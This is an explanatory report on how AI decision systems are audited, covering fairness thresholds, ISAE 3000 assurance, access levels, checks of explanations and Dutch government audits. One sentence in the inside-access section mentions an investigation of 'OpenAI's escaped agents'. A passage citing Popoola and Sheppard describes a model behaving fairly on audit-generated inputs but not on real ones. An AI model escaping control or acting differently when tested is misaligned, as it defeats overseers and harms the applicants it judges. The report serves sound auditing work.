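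For accessibility, the auditor can watch people who use screen readers or have limited English fill in the application form. Ten participants may be enough to reveal a button that screen readers cannot find, but too few to estimate how many people the problem affects. A form that drives people away can also leave the impact ratio unchanged, because under the EEOC's rules someone who withdraws partway through no longer counts as an applicant.

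Interviews can uncover decisions that nobody wrote down. *Auditing AI*, from the telecoms company Orange, summarises an internal audit method from researchers at Google and the Partnership on AI. Auditors using this method ask key staff why they chose a dataset or a model design. An interviewee may misremember or leave out something embarrassing, so the auditor should compare the answers with emails and logs. Interviews matter even more for the working conditions of data workers, who label training examples or rate a model's answers, often for a contractor in another country. Payslips can show whether their wages meet a stated minimum, but the auditor has to ask the workers whether their quotas allow breaks, preferably without the contractor's managers choosing who speaks.

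Energy use can be metered, but the auditor must still decide whether to include the energy used to train the model and how to divide a shared data centre's consumption among its customers. Readers can use the result, perhaps in kilowatt-hours per thousand decisions, to compare two systems measured in the same way, but not to determine how much energy a loan decision is worth.

A rights impact assessment may identify a danger that appears in no dataset, such as a lender's letter that reveals a woman's new address to a violent former partner. But the assessment is a forecast, so it cannot show how often the harm occurs. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian government assessment that converts answers on six areas of risk and two of mitigation into a score, but also requires written answers. The score makes projects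 easier to compare, but it is only as reliable as the answers.

Involving affected people can change the criteria. Refused applicants might care less about a small gap in approval rates than about having to start again after the lender corrects its own mistake. Teixeira and colleagues also recommend involving users in designing explanations, because users notice usability problems early. Workshop participants are seldom typical of those affected, since people with two jobs or no legal residence are likely to stay away. They also have no power over the result unless the auditor has agreed to use their criteria or publish reasons for rejecting them.

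### Which effects are in scope

An auditor who tried to use all these methods on every possible effect would never finish. Sewandono interviewed auditors at a Dutch accountancy firm who drew up their questions from several frameworks and then struggled to decide which ones were relevant. The thesis proposes borrowing the materiality assessment from corporate sustainability reporting, in which a company works out which topics are important enough to report on. An AI auditor would proceed as follows:

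1. Learn how the system works and where its owner uses it.
2. Decide whose perspective the audit will take.
3. Identify the stakeholders and ask them to rank the possible topics.
4. Turn the topics they rank highest into audit questions.

Sewandono tried this in a mock audit of Public Eye, a system that monitors crowds for the city of Amsterdam. The audit took the perspective of the people whose data the system collects. Stakeholders, including frequent and occasional visitors, ranked the topics, and the final questions concerned privacy, transparency and fairness. The exercise showed that an auditor can carry out the procedure, but not that the procedure finds the most harmful effects.

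People tend to rank highest the issues they already know about. A visitor to Amsterdam is unlikely to worry about the wages of whoever labelled the training images. A severe harm to very few people, like the letter with the new address, may also rank low on everyone's list. The method that Orange summarises addresses this by rating each risk on both likelihood and severity. The choice of perspective is another weakness, since the firm's clients mainly wanted audits to manage their reputation and stakeholder relations. It would be safer to use the ranking only to add topics to an audit, never to remove a legal duty or a severe harm.

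An audit of one organisation cannot detect some effects. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4 per cent of people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics got no recommendation for any of them, more than would happen if the decisions were independent. In a simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions were independent. Each employer could pass its own audit while the same people were repeatedly rejected, and only an auditor with the vendor's records could detect this.

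### The dispute over thresholds

After choosing an effect and a measure, auditors still have to decide whether to set a pass mark. A fixed number prevents an employer from waiting for the results and then declaring its gap acceptable. It is also easy to apply, and two auditors with the same data will agree. The EEOC also defends its rule of thumb on the grounds that, in small samples, significance tests often miss even large real differences. Even without a fixed number, if a model works less well for one group, somebody has to decide how large a difference is tolerable, and outsiders may never learn what that person decided unless the threshold is published.

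The main objection to a threshold is that it ignores most of what makes a gap fair or unfair. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise software toolkits that turn the rule into an all-purpose fairness test. A US court would first ask which population to use for the comparison, such as the women of Brooklyn or of all New York City for firefighters who serve Brooklyn. The court would also consider whether the gap was statistically significant, and then weigh business need and less harmful alternatives, as in the traditional test for lenders. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to win such a case. The toolkits' formula also uses the majority group as the reference instead of the group with the highest selection rate, which changes the result whenever a minority group has the highest rate.

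The US Justice Department objects to the guidelines for nearly the opposite reason. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that employers who can be liable for unequal results alone will make decisions based on race to avoid such results, and concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not change the statute or end private and state-law claims. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines.

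Both objections are strongest when the number alone decides the outcome. They are weaker against a threshold that only triggers further questions, although the Office of Legal Counsel believes that even those questions put pressure on employers if the standard of justification is too high. The pymetrics results don't count against thresholds in general, because the researchers found the gaps by applying to each position the same 0.8 limit that the pooled data had passed.

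An auditor could therefore write the criterion in two steps. If any group's ratio for a position is below 0.8, or the gap is statistically significant, the employer must show that its test predicts job performance and that it looked for an equally good test with a smaller gap. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 would pass only with sound evidence of both. The audit would need a separate criterion for fitness for purpose, because the employer that hires by lottery would otherwise pass.

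## What access and evidence does an auditor need?

An employer that has to justify a gap in its selection rates will give the auditor a validity study and records of past decisions. The auditor then has to judge whether this evidence is sufficient and how far to trust it, given that the employer chose it. Accountants have long dealt with both problems. When they check something other than past financial information, such as a sustainability report or compliance with a law, they use *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Auditors of large online platforms have used it too.

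### Reasonable and limited assurance

Any auditor might approve a statement that contains a serious error. Accountants call the chance of this "engagement risk", and ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance that differ in how far the auditor reduces it.

For **reasonable assurance**, the auditor reduces the risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. At the hypothetical lender, the opinion might be that this year's refusal letters named the principal reasons in all material respects. For **limited assurance**, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the letters broke the rule.

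An auditor who read 20 letters and spoke to two managers could truthfully write the second sentence. Readers therefore need to know what work the auditor did, and ISAE 3000 requires the report to summarise it and state that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable engagement. In a limited engagement, the auditor might look for sudden jumps in the lender's quarterly refusal rates. In a reasonable one, the auditor might also rerun the model on applications from every month.

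The IAASB considers that auditors can't ordinarily quantify assurance, so neither limited nor reasonable assurance corresponds to a percentage. Even reasonable assurance leaves some uncertainty, because auditors test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

Some work that companies call an audit gives no assurance under these rules. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the client and the accountant agree on a list of checks, and the accountant reports the results without drawing a conclusion. A firm that only calculated the lender's approval rates by an agreed formula would be doing this kind of work.

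### Sufficient and reliable evidence

ISAE 3000 requires evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. For example, reading 10,000 refusal letters instead of 100 does not help an auditor find out whether the letters match the model, because none of them contains the model's calculations.

The IAASB generally considers evidence more reliable when it comes from outside the auditee, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when someone recorded it at the time. It considers internal records more reliable when the auditee has effective controls over them. It notes that these rules have exceptions. A log that the lender's software wrote during each decision is therefore more reliable than a data scientist's memory of how the model worked last spring, provided that staff could not edit the log. The lender's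 own feature attributions are also internal records, so the auditor should check the software that produced them.

The auditor must also ask the lender to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant that it knows of. If the lender refuses to sign, the refusal is also evidence.

If the lender withholds something the auditor needs, such as the model, the auditor can look for another way to get the same evidence. If there is none, the auditor faces what ISAE 3000 calls a scope limitation and must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or, where the law allows, withdraw. An auditor who never ran the model should not give the lender a clean opinion on whether its letters describe the model correctly.

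### Five ways of gathering evidence

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes five techniques that auditors use under ISAE 3000. The table applies each one to the lender.

| Technique | What the auditor does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Reads refusal letters, model documentation, code and settings | Staff may not follow the documented procedure |
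| Observation | Watches a loan officer review a refusal | The officer may take more care than usual |
| Inquiry | Asks the data scientists why they chose the 10 per cent cut-off | They may misremember or protect themselves |
| Confirmation | Asks a credit bureau whether its records show the same missed payments as the lender's file | The bureau's records may also be wrong |
| Re-performance | Reruns the model on past applications and compares the results with the letters | The lender may have changed the model since |

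The standard also lists recalculation, such as redoing the arithmetic behind an impact ratio, and analytical procedures, such as looking for unexpected changes in monthly figures.

Re-performance is particularly useful for AI because an auditor can run a model on the same loan application as often as necessary, whereas a loan officer can't forget an applicant and decide again. The lender must have kept the application data and the version of the model that scored it. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor also has to repeat each run and compare the answers.

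Solarova and colleagues object that these techniques only check whether a control works at one moment. That is enough for an accounting ledger, where a control that works today will normally work tomorrow unless someone changes it. Systems such as video recommenders respond to their users, so a test on one day may be a poor guide to their behavior over the next month.

The objection applies more to how auditors use the techniques than to ISAE 3000 itself. The standard allows a conclusion about a whole period, although this usually takes more evidence than a conclusion about a single date. The lender's auditor could sample applications from each month and rerun them on the model version used that month. But an auditor's conclusion about a process does not extend to the future, so a lender that retrains its model in January can't rely on an audit of the previous year's versions.

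### The criterion audit

ISAE 3000 applies to many subjects and contains no criteria for AI systems. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes a method for writing them, the "criterion audit", which draws on financial auditing. In this audit, an independent outsider evaluates whether an AI system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The criteria are observable conditions that the system must all meet to comply. Each must let the auditor form an "unambiguous opinion" on whether the system meets it, using evidence the auditor can obtain in that audit.

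A criterion can be unusable because its wording is vague or because the auditor lacks the evidence to decide whether it is met. For example, "Correcting the stated reasons would lead to approval" is clear enough, but an auditor who can't run the model can't check it. Whether a criterion is usable therefore depends partly on the access each audit provides.

A criterion audit has five steps:

1. The auditor learns how the system works and where the auditee uses it.
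2. The auditee submits documents, and the auditor forms a first opinion on each criterion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes the finding on each criterion, the overall result and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate that states whether it passed.

An auditor can test the system directly or verify tests that the auditee has run. Verification is more practical when a company has hundreds of algorithms and its own audit team, but direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping.

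The framework has 14 main criteria for its worked example, New York City's hiring law. Eight concern the calculation of impact ratios, the only analysis the law explicitly requires. For instance, the employer must define which outcome counts as selection, and a supporting criterion requires the employer to justify that choice. Three more require someone in the organisation to be accountable for the risk of bias and to have carried out defined duties. The last three require a risk assessment.

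Not all of these meet the framework's own rule. One requires the risk assessment to show "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", and "appropriate" is as open to dispute here as it is in the AI Act. An auditor could tighten this by requiring a likelihood and a severity rating for every risk. That would make the finding unambiguous, but it would show only that the ratings exist, not that anyone had thought carefully about them.

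### What each kind of access can support

An auditor with black-box access to a lender's model can send it made-up applications and see its decisions, but nothing else. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least this access. Access to the training data or the model's design is not a substitute, because models with the same training data or design can differ in accuracy and fairness, so the auditor needs to test the finished model that the lender uses. Black-box tests also expose few trade secrets, still work if the model's design changes, and can cover situations that have not yet arisen.

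This evidence is valid only if the auditor queries the same model that scores real applicants. The auditor can check this by resubmitting a sample of logged applications and comparing the new scores with the recorded ones.

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) defines a property as testable by queries if any two models that give the same answer to every possible input must either both have it or both lack it. By this definition, an auditor can use queries to test whether the lender's decisions ever depend on years in the current job, but not whether the data scientists chose that input because it correlates with sex, since two teams with different motives could have built identical models.

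A testable claim can still take many queries to check. To find out whether years in the job affect decisions, the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in that input. If 1 per cent of all such pairs get different decisions, the auditor needs to test about 300 random pairs for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

Explanations can reduce this number. If the model is a weighted sum with a cut-off, like a scorecard, one counterfactual (the nearest application with the opposite decision) is enough to show which inputs have weight. It differs from the original application in every input that has weight and in no others. For example, if both applications list the same number of years in the job, that input has no weight. But the proof assumes that the auditee reports the counterfactual truthfully, which may be what the auditor needs to check.

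*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that auditors should have white-box access, meaning access to a model's parameters and internal computations. This lets them interpret the model more thoroughly and retrain it to see what else it can do. Karvonen and Marks needed this access to edit the patterns that language models associated with race and gender. *Black-Box Access* also recommends "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, data and the results of internal tests, which helps auditors decide what to test.

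Cen and Alur give an example from Facebook that shows why such documents are useful. From around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts in users' feeds gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". Only in 2019 did Facebook's own data scientists find that posts that attracted the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula in 2017 could have asked the company to justify the weight, while an auditor with only black-box access would first have had to suspect that emoji reactions affected the ranking.

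The table lists what each kind of access could support at the lender.

| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Changing a given input would change the decision | The developers had a legitimate reason for using that input |
| White-box | A given internal computation affects the score | Loan officers follow the score |
| Documents and code | The lender knew of a risk and planned a test for it | The model in use behaves as the documents describe |
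| Logs of past decisions | The lender approved 70 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women | A refused woman would have got the loan with a higher income |
| Training data | The data include few borrowers under 25 | The model is inaccurate for borrowers under 25 |
| Staff | The team considered another cut-off and rejected it | The team's account of its reasons is accurate |

People disagree about whether black-box access is enough partly because they apply different criteria. Cen and Alur accept that it can't establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. The lender's model has five inputs, so an auditor could settle most questions about individual decisions by querying it. A language model that reads whole CVs has so many possible inputs that clues from inside the model or the company become much more important. In either case, the audit report should state what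 access the auditor had, since readers can't otherwise interpret the result.

Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test to work out what access it needs. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as "the employer complies", and asks what evidence would overturn it at an acceptable error rate. The choice of presumption can decide the outcome. In the earlier example, the impact ratio was 0.70, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.98. Because that interval includes values on both sides of 0.8, the employer passes if the auditor presumes that the true ratio is at least 0.8, but fails if the employer has to prove it. The employer therefore has little reason to hand over more records in the first case and a strong reason to do so in the second.

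### What outsiders can learn from decisions and explanations

Refused applicants and consumer groups usually have less than black-box access. They can't submit test applications and can only pool the decisions and reasons that real applicants received. Companies can manipulate explanations, so these outsiders have good reason to check them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much pooled data they would need to do so.

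A local explanation can be defined as a region plus a simple rule. The region is a set of possible applicants that includes the person who receives the explanation. The rule predicts the model's decisions for people in that region. For one refused applicant, the region might be everyone with two to four missed payments and an income between $30,000 and $35,000, and the rule might be "refuse". With LIME, the rule is a weighted sum of the inputs.

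An explanation's error is the share of people in its region for whom the rule and the model disagree. If the model approves 15 per cent of the people in the applicant's region, the rule "refuse" has an error of 15 per cent. The auditor sets a maximum acceptable error and estimates the share of explanations whose error exceeds it.

To measure the error, the auditor needs to see the model's decisions for other people in the region. If the region is small, a random sample may contain none of them.

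| Share of all applicants in the region | Average number in a sample of 100,000 | Sample needed for 100 on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 100 million |

An auditor needs data on several people in each region to tell whether errors are spread across all the explanations or concentrated in a few. Suppose the data include only one other person in each region, and the rule is wrong for 10 per cent of these people. Every explanation might be wrong for 10 per cent of the people in its region, which could be acceptable. Or one explanation in ten might be wrong for everybody in its region while the rest are perfect. The data would look the same in both cases.

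Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg turned this idea into a lower bound. Let *λ* be the share of applicants in the smallest region, and let *ε* be the larger of the two margins of error that the auditor allows. For any method of auditing, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate falls outside those margins at least a third of the time if the number of cases is no more than:

*n* = *c* ÷ [*ε* × *λ*^(1 − *kε*)]

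*c* and *k* are fixed constants, and ^ marks an exponent. When *ε* is small, the exponent is close to 1, so if the smallest region is ten times smaller, the auditor needs almost ten times as many cases. The paper also describes a method that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/*λ*, so the size of the regions is the main obstacle.

The region an explanation covers is often small because a simple rule rarely matches a complicated model over a wide area. In one artificial example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a weighted sum must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover no more than 3^(1 − *d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of inputs. That limit is 1 in 81 with five inputs and less than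 one in a billion with 20.

The result concerns the worst case, and an explanation based on a few inputs in a table may still cover enough people to audit. It also assumes that the auditor sees a random sample and can't choose whom to test. An auditor with black-box access could make up applications inside a small region and run them, though some might describe people who don't exist. The result does not cover methods based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, because they do not come with a clear region or rule. But SHAP isn't easier to check, because outsiders who receive only "missed payments: 0.4" have no stated prediction to compare with other people's decisions.

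Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that doing so requires an auditor with more access. Passing their test would not guarantee trustworthiness either, because a rule can match the model and still mislead people in another way.

### Proving an explanation false

Outsiders can sometimes do better by looking for false explanations than by trying to confirm true ones. TikTok tells users why it has recommended a video. Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, created automated accounts and compared these reasons with what the accounts had done. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34 per cent of the videos it recommended to an account that had never commented.

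The researchers knew the explanation was false because it described the behaviour of an account they controlled. They did not need to see the algorithm or collect millions of cases. Similarly, a loan applicant who has never missed a payment knows something is wrong if her refusal letter cites missed payments. She can't tell whether the error is in the letter or the lender's data, but she has grounds for a complaint.

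This method can disprove a stated reason but can't confirm one. Even if an account had commented on similar videos, as the stated reason claimed, those comments might not have affected the recommendation. TikTok also always included some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", which users couldn't disprove from their own history.

The 34 per cent figure may also be out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated several earlier audits of the platform's recommendations and found that they were hard to reproduce and that their results often held only briefly. This matters because a regulator that ordered TikTok to correct its explanations would need to repeat the test to check whether the company had complied.

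Solarova and colleagues use the study to warn that an audit is circular if it judges a platform's compliance from explanations the platform itself supplied. The warning also applies to auditors inside a company. An auditor who reads a sample of TikTok's reasons and finds them clearly written has not tested whether they are true. The auditor could test that by comparing the reasons with the accounts' comment histories, which would take little extra access.

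### Inside access and cryptographic proofs

Companies could ease the limits on outsiders by letting a trusted auditor see the model without making it public. They worry that broad access will reveal trade secrets, expose personal data or help attackers find weaknesses, but *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors can have inside access with minimal security risk.

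The simplest arrangement is for the auditor to work on the company's premises and machines. Working on site does not guarantee useful access, though. The outside researchers who investigated OpenAI's escaped agents did so but could not query the main model. The company also has to set aside staff and computers, and the public has to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't see. In the EU, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling also allows a court or data protection authority to examine a disputed explanation along with the trade secrets behind it.

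Cryptography offers a way to check part of an explanation without trusting either the company or an auditor. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, developed a system for explanations made with LIME. For the lender, it would work as follows:

1. The lender publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the model's parameters. It can't later substitute another model without the code failing to match.
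2. An applicant sends her data and a random number. The lender combines this number with one of its own to choose the altered applications that LIME needs, so neither side controls the choice.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else about the secret behind it.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof. If it passes, the lender calculated the explanation correctly from the model it had committed to.

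The researchers tested the system on three public datasets, two of them about credit, using a server with 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. With small neural networks and standard LIME, each proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was at most 13 KB. They also tried a version that first finds the nearest point with the opposite decision and then explains the model there. This should help people far from approval, because ordinary LIME may sample only other refusals near them.

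| Average cost per explanation | Standard LIME | Version that starts near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

A lender that refused 10,000 people a year would need about 195 hours on such a server for standard LIME, or about 810 hours for the other version. A bank could afford the server time for either. However, the neural networks in the experiments had only two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. The lender's model might have several hundred trees, and the experiments do not show how much server time proofs for a model of that size would take. Converting the neural networks into a form that the cryptographic software accepts also reduced their accuracy by about 1 percentage point.

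The proof shows only that the explanation came from the stated model and that the lender followed the stated procedure. It does not show that LIME describes the model faithfully, that the model is fair, or that the applicant's data are correct. It also does not cover cases where a loan officer overrules the model. An applicant could receive a valid proof of a poor explanation, so the auditor would still have to test the model that the lender committed to and examine how the lender's staff use the results.

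## How can one audit test both explanations and social effects?

An auditor with the lender's model, refusal letters and decision logs has most of what they need to test both the explanations and the effects on applicants. A lender can pass either test and fail the other, so honest explanations don't guarantee fair treatment.

| | Acceptable effects | Unacceptable effects |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate explanations | Letters correctly cite missed payments, which predict default equally well for everyone | Letters correctly cite a short time in the current job, a rule that refuses many mothers who would have repaid |
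| Inaccurate explanations | Error rates are similar for men and women, but letters cite missed payments when debt was the reason | Letters cite missed payments to mothers whom the model refused for their short time in the job |

A letter that accurately tells a mother she was refused a loan because of her time in her job explains the lender's decision, but it doesn't show that the rule is justified. Similar error rates across groups also don't help an applicant whose letter gives the wrong reason for the refusal.

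In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe two loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to. Both get the loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. Comparing approval rates would miss this difference. Popoola and Sheppard propose that explanations for people who are alike in every relevant respect should not depend on their group.

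This criterion is risky on its own. If the model judges the two applicants differently, accurate explanations have to differ, and the lender could meet the criterion by giving both people the same false explanation. The auditor should therefore check accuracy first. Any differences between accurate explanations are then evidence against the model rather than the letters.

### A joint test of the lender

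Suppose 2,480 people apply to the lender in a year, and it refuses 1,000 of them. The auditor reruns the model on every refused application and counts the refusal letter as accurate if correcting the reasons it gives would have led to approval. The auditor also works out the quickest realistic way for each refused applicant to qualify.

| | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 480 | 2,480 |
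| Approved | 1,200 (60%) | 280 (58%) | 1,480 (60%) |
| Refused | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Accurate letters | 760 (95%) | 140 (70%) | 900 (90%) |
| Inaccurate letters | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Average time needed to qualify | 8 months | 24 months | 11 months |

The impact ratio is 0.97, and 90 per cent of the letters are accurate. If the criteria were a ratio of at least 0.8 and 90 per cent accuracy overall, the lender would pass. But under-25s, who are a fifth of the people refused, received 60 of the 100 inaccurate letters.

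The auditor can then look for a common fault in those 60 letters. Perhaps most of them leave out years in the current job, which count heavily against people who have just started work. Young applicants also tend to have smaller debts, so their approval rate looks normal. The auditor now knows to check the effects of job history, and can ask whether young borrowers with short job histories really default more often. Separate audits of the letters and the approval rates could easily have missed the connection.

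A gap like this can arise unintentionally. Popoola and Sheppard cite research by Begley and colleagues that found that explanations were systematically worse for demographic minorities. LIME and SHAP tend to approximate a model less well where there are few similar applicants.

If checking a letter takes a lot of work, the choice of sample matters. A random sample of 100 letters would include about 20 from under-25s, and the estimated accuracy of those letters could easily be off by 19 percentage points. With 50 letters from each group, the margin for under-25s would shrink to about 11 points for the same amount of work. The auditor would then have to weight the two groups by their real sizes to estimate overall accuracy.

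Popoola and Sheppard also sketch a proof that an explanation method that only queries a model cannot certify that its explanations are fair. A model could behave fairly on the artificial applications that explanation software generates and unfairly on real ones. The proof depends on the difference between artificial and real applications, so resubmitting logged applications makes the deception much harder.

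### The cost of getting approved

Recourse is a refused applicant's chance of getting a different decision by changing something. In the example, older applicants can typically qualify by paying off debt for eight months, while many under-25s can only wait until they have spent longer in their jobs. A 22-year-old who is told to come back in two years may have received an accurate explanation, but she has worse recourse than a 40-year-old whose explanation is equally accurate.

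Popoola and Sheppard list equal cost of recourse among five requirements for a fair system of explanations. To test it, the auditor has to decide what counts as a cost. If the cost is the number of inputs to change, the two groups are equal, since each changes one. Young applicants pay less money, because waiting is free, but their change takes three times as long. Months are probably the best unit for people who need a loan soon, but the audit report should explain the choice.

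Averages can mislead here too. Suppose a new model refused the same 200 people under 25 as before, plus another 200 who each needed only two months to qualify. The average time that refused under-25s needed to qualify would fall from 24 months to 13, although the lender had refused twice as many of them. The auditor should therefore report recourse alongside approval rates, and count separately anyone who has no realistic way to qualify.

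A gap in recourse does not prove that the lender has done anything wrong. If people new to their jobs do default more often, closing the gap would mean lending to riskier applicants or charging others more. As with the impact ratio, it is better for an auditor to respond to a gap by making the lender justify its rule than by failing the lender automatically.

Another of the five requirements is that every group should be equally able to understand, contest and act on explanations. Popoola and Sheppard know of no existing metric for this, so the auditor needs to test it with people. The auditor could use the exercise in which refused applicants say what they would change before reapplying, provided that enough people from each group take part to compare the groups.

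### Why one combined score misleads

Suppose an auditor gives the lender 0.95 for explainability, 0.55 for fairness and 0.90 for robustness, and the lender advertises the average:

(0.95 + 0.55 + 0.90) ÷ 3 = 0.80

A lender that scores 0.55 on fairness can have the same 0.80 average as a lender that scores 0.80 on all three measures. If the fairness score is an impact ratio, though, 0.55 means that one group gets loans at little more than half the rate of another. Giving fairness double weight lowers the first lender's average only to 0.74. With equal weights, that lender could even let fairness fall to 0.45 and keep its average by raising robustness from 0.90 to 1.00.

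The three numbers also measure different things. One might be a share of letters, another a ratio of approval rates, and the third the similarity of a model's answers before and after small changes. A gain of 0.1 in one need not make up for a loss of 0.1 in another.

Teixeira and colleagues built a dashboard that covers fairness, explainability, robustness, transparency, bias, sustainability and legal compliance. They claim that assessing these together supports more holistic and accountable use of AI. The dashboard sensibly shows the dimensions separately, but its fairness score is a weighted sum of five measures. They tried it on a model trained on 1,000 German credit records, comparing applicants under 25 with everyone else before and after a correction meant to equalise error rates.

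| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 12.38% | 0.38% |
| Gap in error rates | 27.39% | 29.47% |
| Combined bias score | 7.25% | 3.66% |

The combined score fell by half, which Teixeira and colleagues count as an improvement, but the gap that the correction was supposed to close grew. The formula gives the gap in approval rates a weight of 0.32 and the gap in error rates only 0.12. Those two terms alone reproduce the published scores exactly, so the other three seem to have contributed nothing, though two of them can never be zero under the published formula. Someone who saw only the combined score would have missed both problems.

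The other dimensions also have weaknesses. For explainability, 36 people looked at three refusals and chose a Shapley-based method's explanations as the easiest to understand. This measured their preference, not whether the explanations matched the model. For robustness, the researchers divided each model's performance on manipulated data by its performance on real data. A decision tree scored highest, at 77 per cent, largely because its performance on real data was the worst and had little room to fall. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and expect developers to discard weak models earlier, but an average that included that score would still reward the tree.

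### Nine algorithms in the Dutch government

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, has used a method that does not use averages. It introduced its framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) lists the five areas of the 2024 version: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. The ethics area includes fairness, transparency and explainability, and overlaps with the other four.

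*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) examined systems then in use at nine organisations. In choosing them, the court looked for high risk, a large effect on citizens or businesses, and a variety of types. Three of the nine systems met all the basic requirements. The table draws on that report and on the court's announcement, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

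| Organisation | What the algorithm helps to do | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decide who is medically fit to drive | Met the requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Match traffic fines to number plates | Met the requirements |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Check benefit payments | Met the requirements |
| Police | Forecast where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
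| Migration directorate | Check whether a foreign national is already registered | Outsourced without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| Identity data office | Assess passport photographs | Could not verify that the assessments were correct |
| Enterprise agency | Decide on Covid-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Tax administration's benefits department | Award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
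| Social Insurance Bank | Assess state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Most of these findings concern whether an organisation had its algorithm under control. The police failed because they did not check for bias, not because the court had measured any. A pass shows that the basic safeguards existed, but not that outcomes were equal or that citizens received the true reasons for decisions about them.

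The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on their shortcomings, but the court called the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The court also warned that switching off an algorithm has risks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

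The court has included AI in its annual audits since 2022. Two of its staff, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, describe four steps:

1. Rate each control in the framework as effective, partly effective or ineffective.
2. Rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control means high risk, unless the context or another safeguard justifies a lower rating.
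3. Decide whether the algorithm complies with the framework.
4. If it does not, decide whether to record a shortcoming against the minister.

Under this procedure, excellent privacy records can't make up for a missing bias check. The second step requires judgement, so the auditors' report should say which safeguard led them to lower a rating. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen add that there is still no standard way to deal with bias, and that organisations with weak governance tend to be weak in the other areas too. For instance, an organisation that doesn't monitor an algorithm's performance usually can't provide evidence about the model either.

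Brand and colleagues consider the framework very detailed but criticise it for leaving out the effects of AI on human rights in general. They would also separate bias and fairness from robustness and safety, which the framework groups under "model and data". Few systems have had this kind of scrutiny. DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the court later found 433 AI systems that the government was using or testing, about half of which had no proper risk assessment.

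### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. It was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers did while finding more real errors. During an investigation, officials can demand an applicant's bank statements and visit her home. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* published an account of the project in June 2025, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces it.

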